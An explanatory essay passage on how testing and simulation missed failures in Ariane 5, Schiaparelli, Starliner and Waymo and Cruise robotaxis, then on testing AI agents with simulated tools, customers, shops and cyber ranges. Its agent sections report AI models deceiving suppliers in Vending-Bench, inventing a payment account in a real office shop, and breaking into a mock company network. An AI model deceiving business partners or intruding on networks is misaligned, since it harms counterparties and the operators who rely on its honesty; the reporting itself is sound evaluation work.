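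John Mulholland, who managed Boeing's Starliner programme, told reporters that the joint test with the rocket's maker would have revealed the error if it had run "a number of minutes longer". He said the team had not recognised how much depended on the clock (Spaceflight Now, *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*).

After this failure, engineers searched the rest of the software during the flight and found another error. Starliner's service module, which carries thrusters, separates from the crew capsule before re-entry and must then move clear of it. Its controller needs one map of the thrusters and valves while the two are joined and a different map after they separate. The software had only the first map, so the service module could have hit the capsule and damaged its heat shield.

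Boeing had tested this software with an emulator, a simulated version of the controller, because the real one was in New Mexico for thruster tests. The emulator did not have the correct map either. By the time of the flight, the real controller was back in the laboratory. Engineers repeated the sequence there, found the error and sent a correction to the spacecraft before re-entry. Jim Chilton, who ran Boeing's space and launch business, told SpaceNews that he doubted they would have found the error without the first failure.

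*NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (Burghardt, 2020) reports that the review ended with 80 recommendations. Of these, 21 concerned testing and simulation, including one for an end-to-end test before every flight. The public evidence is weaker than for the two European accidents because the full list is proprietary, as Universe Today's *NASA has a Pretty Big Checklist for Boeing to Fix on Starliner* notes, and much of the explanation of the tests comes from Boeing's own manager.

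### Comparing the omissions

The main errors differ in what the tests lacked.

| | Ariane 5 | Schiaparelli | Starliner's clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition in flight | Faster increase in horizontal speed | Violent swinging under the parachute | Clock reading taken too early |
| Engineers' assumption | The value would stay within its limit | The motion would not saturate the sensor | The clock was not critical to the test |
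| Omission from testing | The real inertial unit on the new trajectory | Supersonic changes in the parachute's area | A single run from countdown through the burn |
| Kind of omission | Wrong input range | Wrong model of physics | Missing interaction between parts tested separately |

An input-range error can be easy to expose once testers have the right data. Ariane 5's engineers had already simulated the planned trajectory, so they only needed to apply it to the inertial unit. Schiaparelli's engineers needed knowledge from outside their simulator, such as NASA's flight experience and wind-tunnel results. A normal launch was enough to trigger Starliner's clock error, so exposing it required no better physics modeling or unusual inputs.

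These categories overlap. The Ariane 5 failure also involved an interaction that separate tests missed, and Schiaparelli crashed because of both the parachute's motion and the long-lasting flag. Starliner's second error was closer to Schiaparelli's faulty sensor model, because testers used a stand-in that differed from the spacecraft's equipment.

Checking software against its specification would not have prevented all of these failures. ESA's specialists found that Schiaparelli's software performed as expected. It even reproduced a sign error from an incomplete requirement, although this did not affect the outcome. Ariane 5's inertial units also shut down as specified. But Starliner's software contained a coding error that a longer test of the intended sequence could have revealed.

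### Hindsight and the cost of testing

After an accident, investigators know where to look, so they can name a test that would have caught the error. They also study failures far more closely than successes. Suppose 100 missions replace an important component with a model during testing, and two fail because of it. Inquiries would find the omission in both failures, but the other 98 missions would have succeeded despite the same omission. Ariane 4 flew with the vulnerable inertial software without this failure because its trajectory kept the value within the limit.

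The Schiaparelli project had cancelled a high-altitude drop test of the parachute. The test would have taken place below the speed of sound, and the board concluded that it would not have revealed the supersonic motion.

Asking what engineers decided before the flight can reduce hindsight bias. On Ariane 5, they deliberately excluded the trajectory from the inertial reference unit's specification and left the real units out of the system simulations. They knew about these omissions but did not recognize the danger. Lions reports that the reasons for leaving some variables unprotected were hard for outside reviewers to see, though not deliberately hidden.

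Boeing also chose to divide the Starliner tests. Mulholland said the team considered this more logical than a single computer run of more than 25 hours from launch to docking, and he denied that anyone had taken shortcuts. Boeing chose to use an emulator too, but the emulator's incorrect thruster map appears to have been a mistake. In a statement quoted by Quartz, NASA said tests had missed the defects "despite their detectability".

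The Schiaparelli engineers, however, did not knowingly accept a risk of saturation, because they did not expect it. The decision to accept a simplified parachute model is harder to judge, since supersonic inflation is difficult to model accurately. There is less excuse for the failure to measure the flag, which would have required no new theory of parachutes. The project was also short of money throughout, and the next launch opportunity was 26 months away. The board said this schedule pressure encouraged shortcuts in the design of the software's fault handling.

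The missing test also looks like less effort after an accident. A few extra minutes of testing would have exposed Starliner's clock error, but nobody knew beforehand that this boundary between segments mattered. It is fairer to judge the effort by a complete rehearsal. Boeing and NASA later ran one that lasted five days and took several months to prepare, according to SciTechDaily.

AVweb's *Boeing 'Almost Lost' Starliner to Software Glitches* reports that Boeing budgeted $410 million for a repeat flight and repairs. A complete rehearsal costing, say, $20 million would have paid for itself on average if it had at least a 4.9% chance (20/410) of preventing that expense. At that price, engineers would have needed only a modest suspicion that something was wrong to justify the rehearsal.

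The cost of testing Ariane 5's real inertial units is less clear. The Lions report describes a system test with a moving table as quite expensive and one with entirely artificial signals as cheaper, but gives no prices. The 1992 decision to leave the real units out of system tests also rested on technical limits, so more money would not have removed every objection. For Schiaparelli, measuring how long the saturation flag stayed on would probably have cost far less than testing a parachute at supersonic speed, and either could have revealed a problem.

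A fairer standard is whether engineers could have justified the test without knowing how the mission would fail. They could have required each reused component to run with the new mission's inputs, which would have covered Ariane 5's overflow. They could also have required each test segment to start from the state in which the previous one ended, which would have covered Starliner's clock. Schiaparelli is a harder case because no short rule identifies every missing physical effect, but engineers could have decided in advance to test what the software does when a sensor reaches its limit, whatever the cause.

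Inquiries can also miss causes. Five thrusters failed as Starliner approached the space station on its first crewed flight in 2024. In a letter quoted by NASASpaceflight (2026), NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, later wrote that investigations of the capsule's earlier flights had often stopped at the immediate cause of a problem and had sometimes got even that wrong. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, tests before the 2019 flight had already shown that the thrusters might exceed their qualified temperature limits, and NASA accepted the risk without resolving it.

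## What did robotaxi failures on public roads show about earlier testing?

The public learns less about how robotaxis were tested than it did about Ariane 5 and Schiaparelli, where the investigating boards could examine what engineers had simulated and published much of it. When an American company finds a safety defect in its cars, it sends NHTSA a recall report describing the cars' behaviour, the risk, the sequence of events and the remedy. The form has no field for tests run before the failure. Waymo left the field for the cause blank in all four of its reports discussed here, though it gave some explanation under other headings. Most links between these failures and a simulation are therefore inferences.

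### A pedestrian under a Cruise car

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m).

Cruise commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to review the car's data. Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor side impact because it clears the road. The software also failed to keep track of the pedestrian after the collision, although her legs were still in view of one camera.

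Cruise recalled 950 cars that November. It estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a fleet that drives 5 million miles has between a 5% and a 39% chance of at least one such crash, so Cruise could not count on road testing to reveal the problem.

Cruise may never have simulated a person under the car, but other explanations also fit. Its engineers might have simulated such collisions but ended each run at the moment of impact, much as Boeing's first Starliner test ended before the clock error could matter. Or they might have continued the runs but given the software the pedestrian's true position, which the real car did not have.

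### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm to let children on or off. In September 2025, some of Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for these buses. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The cars already had a feature that kept them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off while the stop arm was still out.

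The feature for making way had not caused this behaviour before, and the new prediction method may well have been more accurate overall. Engineers who compared its predictions with recorded traffic could have found an improvement and missed the danger. They could also have missed it in a closed-loop test that counted a pass as soon as the car stopped. Waymo did not say in its report whether it ran either kind of test.

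Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October and installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, after what it called "successful validation". The report contains no other information about testing. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for the behaviour and no collisions, and it formally recalled 3,067 cars in December.

The violations continued. The school district in Austin, Texas, wrote that it had recorded 19 violations, five of them after Waymo promised that an update would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had counted 24 by mid-January. In December, Waymo had used two of its cars to collect data around seven of the district's buses, in what it said were different light patterns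 and conditions. This suggests that the company wanted better data on how its cars perceive a bus's signals. If some cars were misreading the lights, correcting the rule about blocking buses would not have fixed that.

Philip Koopman, who made the heavy-tail argument about rare surprises, doubts that Waymo's explanation covers all the cases. He points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that in many of the videos the car does not visibly stop or even slow down. The incident that prompted the federal investigation also looks different from the one in the recall report. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the car under investigation came out of a side street, crossed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around it. If there were two faults, Waymo could have correctly validated the repair of one and left the other in place.

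In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the incidents it had counted happened after Waymo finished installing the software fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The fix may still have prevented many violations, though it did not prevent them all. The faulty release was widely used for about two months before the fix, and almost a year passed afterwards, so if violations had continued at a constant rate, about 85% of the incidents would have come after it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

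In December 2025, NHTSA told Waymo to provide information that the recall form leaves out, including a description of every test and simulation of the behaviour and the measures and criteria used to judge the results. Investigators could use the answers to tell whether Waymo had tested the wrong situations or had tested the right ones with a poor pass criterion.

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

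One of the Austin violations had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gave a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on the opposite side of the road. It sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus too.

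A simulated test of this encounter must model the assistant as well as the bus. If the simulated assistant always answers correctly, the car waits and passes the test. To estimate the real risk, testers would have to measure how often assistants make mistakes. Suppose a car asks for help at 1 in 20 stopped buses and assistants give the wrong answer 1 time in 100. The car would then wrongly pass 1 in 2,000 stopped buses. A fleet that meets 1,000 stopped buses a day would average one violation every two days from this cause alone.

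Even this estimate could be too low. Cars send requests for help when a scene is hard to interpret, and the assistant may also find it hard, particularly if they can see it only through the car's cameras. Testers would need to measure the error rate on the scenes that cars send. However, 12 January was clear and it was daylight, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

### Many cars asking for help at once

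Remote assistants can also respond too slowly, especially when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped at intersections and blocked traffic.

Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person that they may go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit intersections that day, but they sent so many requests that a backlog formed and some cars waited where they were.

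An invented example shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose 40 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 80 a minute. On a normal day, cars send 20 requests a minute and get help at once. During a power cut they send 120, and the backlog grows by 40 every minute. After ten minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and the newest request will wait five minutes for an assistant. If each car asked half as often, there would be 60 requests a minute and no lasting backlog.

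Testing one car at an unlit intersection would not reveal this. The car would request help, get an answer in 30 seconds and drive on. The test would still measure how often a car requests help, which engineers need to know for a separate simulation of the whole fleet. They would also have to model how stopped cars hold up others, which might then request help too.

Waymo may have simulated such a surge before December and assumed too few requests, so the backlog does not prove that it had tested only single cars. In response, Waymo gave the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross intersections with less hesitation. This reduces requests but also removes some human checks.

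### Detecting a hazard and responding wrongly

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and drove on, as Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The company recalled 3,791 cars.

The car's sensors had therefore worked, and more realistic images of floodwater would not have addressed the failure. Waymo had also already simulated a flooded street, which it included in its World Model announcement in February. It isn't known whether Waymo used such scenes to test the decision to stop. That test would require simulated water that can stall a car or carry it away.

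Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This narrows the operational design domain without changing how the cars respond to a flood, and it depends on predicting where floods will be. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy.

An earlier recall concerned a weakness that Waymo already knew about. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo wrote that it had identified these collisions as an area for improvement and was already working on updates when NHTSA opened its investigation in May 2024. The company kept driving during that work, and the software that "significantly reduced" the risk did not reach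 the whole fleet until December 2024.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a recall in November 2026 followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed a police officer directing traffic by hand until something temporarily hid the officer from view. A car that recognises every hand signal in simulation can still make this mistake on the road if the simulated officer was never hidden. Waymo finished installing the fix on 6 November, two weeks before it announced the recall.

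### Closed freeway lanes as a test of a repair

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that its cars had already been driving on California freeways for years. The company also uses closed courses and phased road tests before it expands. The problems that followed had therefore gone undetected in real driving as well as in whatever simulation Waymo had done.

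In the table below, the events up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The later ones come from the second recall, as described in Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how the cars respond to closures |
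| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 June | Waymo starts installing new software |
| 25 June | Freeway service begins to resume |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
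| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall, covering 4,488 cars |

Waymo's April measures did not prevent the May entries, which happened differently from the earlier ones. In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise closure signs at the ramps. In the Bay Area, they were already on the freeway and crossed a line of cones from the next lane. Waymo said that the cars in the May entries may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding another hazard. Simulated tests could have missed the second problem if they covered closed lanes and other hazards only separately, because exposing it would require both in the same scenario.

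The June software was a more thorough fix. It recognized construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and let remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered one.

The next reported incident came 98 days after service began to resume. That gap was weak evidence that Waymo's repair had worked. The 13 entries in spring had occurred on only three days in about six months of public service, because several cars ran into trouble on the same day. If such days come at random about once every two months, there is a 20% chance of having none in 98 days even if the repair has no effect. The chance of having none in six months is 5%. The calculation assumes the same amount of freeway driving before and after the repair, and it counts each day as a single event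 because cars with the same software can all make the same mistake at the same closure.

Simulation ought to help, because engineers can run a repaired car through thousands of closures in a night. Waymo presumably ran such tests before 25 June, but the repair could have passed them and still failed in October for several reasons. The simulated closures might have been too similar to those from the spring. Real cones, signs and lights might have produced different sensor readings from the simulated ones. A later software release might also have undone part of the repair, just as the August 2025 release had disturbed the cars' behaviour around buses. Waymo attributed the autumn incidents to unusual circumstances, which fits the first explanation best but doesn't exclude the others.

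California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from freeways mainly because earlier fixes had failed. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", the department said (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and noted that nobody was hurt, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

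Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. To resume them in California, it must show the DMV that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. As of 30 November, Waymo had no final remedy for the second recall and was still testing on freeways with trained specialists in the cars.

### Sorting the failures

The cases call for different changes to testing.

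| Kind of failure | Cases | Test that might have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Condition probably absent from tests | Cruise's trapped pedestrian; the hidden police officer | Continue the run after a collision; hide the officer partway through |
| Known condition, wrong response | Floods; gates and chains; school buses; freeway closures | Simulate the consequences of a bad decision, and run until the car has moved on |
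| Interaction across the fleet | The San Francisco power cut | Simulate many cars sharing a limited number of assistants |
| Error by human support | The bus in Austin on 12 January | Use assistants who make mistakes at a measured rate |

The first row is the least certain, because outsiders can see that a car failed but not whether its tests left out the scenario. The second row contains half of the cases. School buses and roadworks would appear on almost any list of driving situations, so a longer list alone would not have prevented these failures. Engineers also had to include enough variations of each situation and decide what the car should do in it.

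A failure can fit more than one row. The freeway failures involved both poor recognition and wrong priorities, and the Austin car needed human help because it could not resolve the question by itself.

### Safer on average

Waymo usually responds to criticism by saying that its cars crash much less than human drivers do. In June 2026 it claimed 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths over more than 170 million miles, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. By November, Potter reports, it claimed 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

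Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo described the method in 2025, when they compared human drivers' crash rates with Waymo's over its first 56.7 million miles without a human driver on board. They counted Waymo's crashes at several levels of severity, regardless of fault, and divided them by the miles driven. They calculated the human rates from police crash records and traffic estimates for the same areas, and corrected for injury crashes not reported to police, since Waymo has to report even minor ones.

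Crashes in real traffic are much better evidence than simulated ones, and differences of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. However, Waymo's own researchers made the comparison, and the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or speeding. The 2025 comparison covered only surface streets, so it provided no evidence about freeways.

Even a perfectly measured average crash rate would not rule out a serious weakness in one kind of situation. Suppose human drivers cause 100 injury crashes over some distance, one of them at a school bus stopped to let children off. A robotaxi fleet has five times as many crashes at such buses but 82% fewer everywhere else. Over the same distance, it would have 5 crashes at buses and 17.8 elsewhere. Its total of 22.8 would be 77% lower than the human drivers' total, despite the fivefold increase at buses.

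Koopman therefore argues that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each situation. He also questions how well the accumulated miles apply to the current software. The bus failures support this doubt. By Waymo's own account, the behaviour first appeared with a single release, so millions of miles driven with earlier versions could not have revealed it.

Koopman's comparison of Waymo with human drivers at school buses is weaker. He divides 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars in Austin to get a rate of 12%, against roughly 1% of the area's human drivers. But a robotaxi works all day and may meet far more buses than a private car. If it met 12 times as many, the rates per bus would be about equal. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the number needed for a fair comparison.

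Another case shows how much a simulated comparison depends on the reference driver. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA opened an investigation, and its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records one injury. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact and that, according to its model, an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If the model driver started at the robotaxi's speed, as in the reconstructed Chandler crashes, the comparison doesn't account for a careful driver who might have approached the school more slowly.

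The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when school buses carry children, and Waymo refused. If Waymo's cars are safer on average than human drivers, a suspension would put some passengers at greater risk because they would travel with human drivers instead, who also pass stopped school buses. To limit that risk, Koopman proposes keeping the cars away only from the areas around stopped buses until Waymo has proved that it has fixed the problem. He notes that school districts publish their stops and approximate times, so Waymo could plan routes around them.

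## What carries over to testing general AI agents?

Unlike a robotaxi, a general AI agent may have many jobs. The agent consists of a language model (a neural network that reads and writes text) connected to tools such as a web browser, a database or a payment system. The same model might answer a shop's customers, write software or look for weaknesses in a company's network. Developers usually test agents in constructed environments, which are artificial settings built for a test and depend on the same kinds of assumptions as a driving simulator.

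### The parts of an agent test

Suppose a shop is testing an agent that handles refunds. In one task, a customer wants a refund because her $60 kettle arrived broken. The shop's policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, to the card used for the purchase. The agent has one tool for looking up orders and another for issuing refunds.

| Part of a driving simulator | Refund test | How it could mislead |
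|---|---|---|
| Starting state | A database of invented orders | Each invented customer has one order; a real one may have bought two kettles |
| Transition rule | A refund tool that updates the database | The tool always replies at once; a real payment service may pay and then time out |
| Sensor model | The text that the agent receives | Every record is complete; real ones have gaps and old notes |
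| Other road users | A simulated customer, often another language model | The customer gives the order number without being asked |
| Scenarios | A set of tasks | Most requests are within the policy |
| Pass criterion | A grader that checks the final database | An agent passes even if it never checked who was asking |

This test is closed-loop because a refund changes what the agent finds when it next looks up the order. A fixed list of questions about the refund policy would be more like replaying a recorded drive.

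As with wet and dry roads, the mix of tasks affects the score. An agent that correctly handles 95% of permitted refunds but only 50% of requests it should refuse scores 90.5% if it should refuse one request in ten and 77% if it should refuse four in ten.

An error in the refund tool might not affect the score. If the real payment service times out after issuing a refund in 1 of every 500 cases and the agent always tries again, a shop that issues 1,000 refunds a day will pay about two customers twice every day.

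### Simulated tools

Building a realistic version of every tool takes a lot of work. In *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023), Ruan, Dong and colleagues avoided most of it with ToolEmu, a system in which the language model GPT-4 read each of the agent's commands and wrote a plausible reply in place of the real tool. They ran agents through 144 test cases with 36 sets of tools, and a second language model judged whether the agent had done something risky.

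Reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures would be valid in the real world. This is close to the result of the Lincoln track tests, where 5 of 8 runs confirmed a simulated failure, but those tests used a real car, while ToolEmu's reviewers judged what would happen. The figure also covers only failures, so it doesn't show how often an agent passed in ToolEmu but would have failed with real tools. It is based on 2023 models, and newer ones may imitate tools better.

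A language model can also contradict itself when it imitates a tool, for example by reporting a bank balance of $500 and then $450 with no payment in between. Testers can avoid this by giving the agent working software with invented data. The test's remaining assumptions are then mostly about the people who use the software.

### Simulated customers

τ-bench, a widely used set of 165 tasks for customer-service agents, combines a working database with a simulated customer. A language model receives written instructions, such as to return an item or change a flight, and chats with the agent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the same customers and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

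People wrote shorter, less polite messages than the simulated customers. Of the messages people wrote, 29% were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% of those from GPT-4o, one of the simulators. Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once, such as a full name, email address and order number, while a person might give only a first name. An agent that is bad at asking for missing information can therefore do well in the simulation.

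Four simulators specially trained to imitate people gave lower success rates than real people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following instructions, not to greater realism. They also tried to improve an ordinary simulator by adding their findings to its instructions. Over 50 tasks, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

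The people in this study were also playing customers, so they had no money of their own at stake. If a participant forgot an instruction, the agent could fail, because the grader expected every change the instructions called for. Some of the 14-point gap may therefore come from careless role-playing.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found errors in both directions. They chose 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, ranging from tasks where the agent had failed all five runs with a simulated customer to tasks where it had succeeded in all five. The simulated success rate was therefore 50% by design. It was 45.2% with American participants in place of the simulated customer, so the simulator seems only slightly optimistic overall.

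At individual levels, however, the simulated and human rates differed by about 15 percentage points on average. With people, the agent completed 30.8% of the tasks it had never completed in simulation, but only 39.0% of those it had completed 60% of the time. The way the researchers sorted the tasks may explain part of the first difference, since an agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail five runs in a row about a third of the time. It is unlikely to explain the second, because the agent averaged 68% over all retail tasks, so repeating the simulated runs should have raised the 60% group's rate slightly, if anything.

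Changing the simulated customer can also make the same agent look better. Across all 115 retail tasks, the agent's score ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, depending on which of four language models played the customer. A developer who changed the simulator and the agent at the same time could mistake the simulator's effect for an improvement in the agent.

An average can also hide poor performance for a particular group. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The simulated results were less accurate for AAVE speakers. Among participants aged 55 and over, the gap between the two groups was almost 19 points, although Seshadri and colleagues could recruit only 22 AAVE speakers in that age range.

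### Graders

τ-bench's grader checks whether the final database matches the expected one. When Zhou's team asked participants for their own verdicts, people considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the grader had failed. They considered it unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that the grader had passed.

If the grader passed 63.6% of these conversations, it and the participants disagreed on roughly 47 of every 100. Their overall success rates would still be similar, at about 64% for the grader and 68% for the participants, so comparing only those rates would hide most of the disagreement.

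The participants' verdicts are not always better than the grader's, because a customer cannot see the database and may be happy with a refund that the policy forbids. But the grader's single pass or fail also leaves out things that matter to a shop, such as whether the agent explained a refusal clearly. Language models cannot easily replace human judges. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like than people did, but was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

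### A simulated shop and a real one

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has run similar businesses in simulation and in reality. In the simulation, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email and sets prices. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, using information about real companies.

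The program simulates customers with a formula. For each product, GPT-4o chooses a reference price, a base level of daily sales and an elasticity, which determines how strongly sales respond to price. With an elasticity of −2, for example, a price 20% above the reference would reduce sales by about 40%. The program then adjusts sales for the day, season, weather and variety of products, and adds random noise.

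Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished its five runs with an average of $2,218 in cash and inventory, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844. But the model's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. In its shortest run, the model tried to restock the machine before the goods had arrived, declared the business closed, and then tried to contact the FBI about the daily fee.

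In 2025, Anthropic let a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*. Employees talked the agent into discounts and free goods over Slack. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time it told customers to send money to an account it had invented. When someone offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind.

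The simulated customers in Vending-Bench did not send messages, so none of them could ask for a discount. The simulator modelled how prices affect sales but not how customers can persuade a shopkeeper to change the price. However, it had revealed that agents sometimes lost track of reality during long runs, and this also happened in the real shop. The shop's agent described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and the next day it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer.

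The comparison is not exact, because the models and products differed. The real shop was also partly artificial, closer to a mixed-reality driving test than to driving on a public road. Andon Labs played the wholesaler, the agent's email tool could not send real emails, and many customers enjoyed trying to make the agent misbehave.

Anthropic later gave the shop newer models and better tools. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, and it had instructions to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. By December 2025, weeks with a loss had largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025). But employees had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, which made the test easier. The agent may therefore have improved less than the profits suggest.

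The agent was still easy to manipulate. It was ready to agree to a fixed price for onions for January delivery until someone pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When Anthropic lent the agent to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, journalists talked it into giving away all its inventory, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, as PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports.

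Andon Labs used its experience with real shops to improve the simulator. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a new version with adversarial suppliers and delivery problems. GPT-6 Astra, the leading model on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard, made an average of about $15,500 in a simulated year.

Vending-Bench scores an agent by its final bank balance, which the agent can increase by cheating suppliers, so a high score doesn't show that it ran the business honestly. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived suppliers. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

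AI agents still have difficulty running real shops. In September 2026, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarised a newspaper report that Andon Labs' store was losing money fast and had no customers. A city store presumably costs much more to run than a vending machine, so the difference between the store's losses and the simulated profits does not measure the simulator's error.

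### A network without defenders

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can break into computer networks. It uses cyber ranges, which are mock company networks. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest range, Zero Energy. The range imitates a research company's network, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

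In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), models had to recover a scrambled form of an administrator's password from a company's research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Based on the 12 successes in 12 runs, we can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network is at least 78%. That estimate doesn't extend to other networks, because all the runs used the same one.

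Readers need to know the test conditions to judge what the result means for a real company. AISI published many of them, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) summarises those.

| Condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| AISI tested the models without their usual cyber safeguards | The public versions may refuse or do worse |
| The network had automated protection but no person or AI responding to attacks | A security team might have stopped the models |
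| A badly configured router gave the models access to protected internal services | Made the task easier than AISI intended |
| Some Windows protections for stored passwords were off | Probably made it easier |
| The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards | Probably made it easier |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Could go either way, with fewer ways in but less to search |
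| No human helped the models | Made it harder than it would be for a skilled attacker using AI |

The lack of a security team is a known limitation of AISI's method. AISI had written that its earlier ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for triggering alerts. Zero Energy added defensive tools but still had no active defenders.

The result could be a false alarm for a company whose security team would notice the attack. False confidence is also possible because, as AISI acknowledges, GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

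AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable for the models' ability to find weaknesses, since better tools or human help could only add to it. It is less convincing for their chance of success against a defended company, because several of AISI's conditions made the attack easier.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by another testing company, found no successful attacks by that model on fully hardened targets. The two organisations may use "hardened" differently, so their results don't necessarily conflict. In Irregular's tests, the model's average success rate was 100% on simulated network attacks but 52% on avoiding detection, which suggests that active defenders could make a large difference.

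In the next version of the range, AISI plans to start some tests outside the network and others with access to part of it, according to Thesis9. Comparing the results should show how much a head start like the one from the faulty router helps.

### Copying a digital environment

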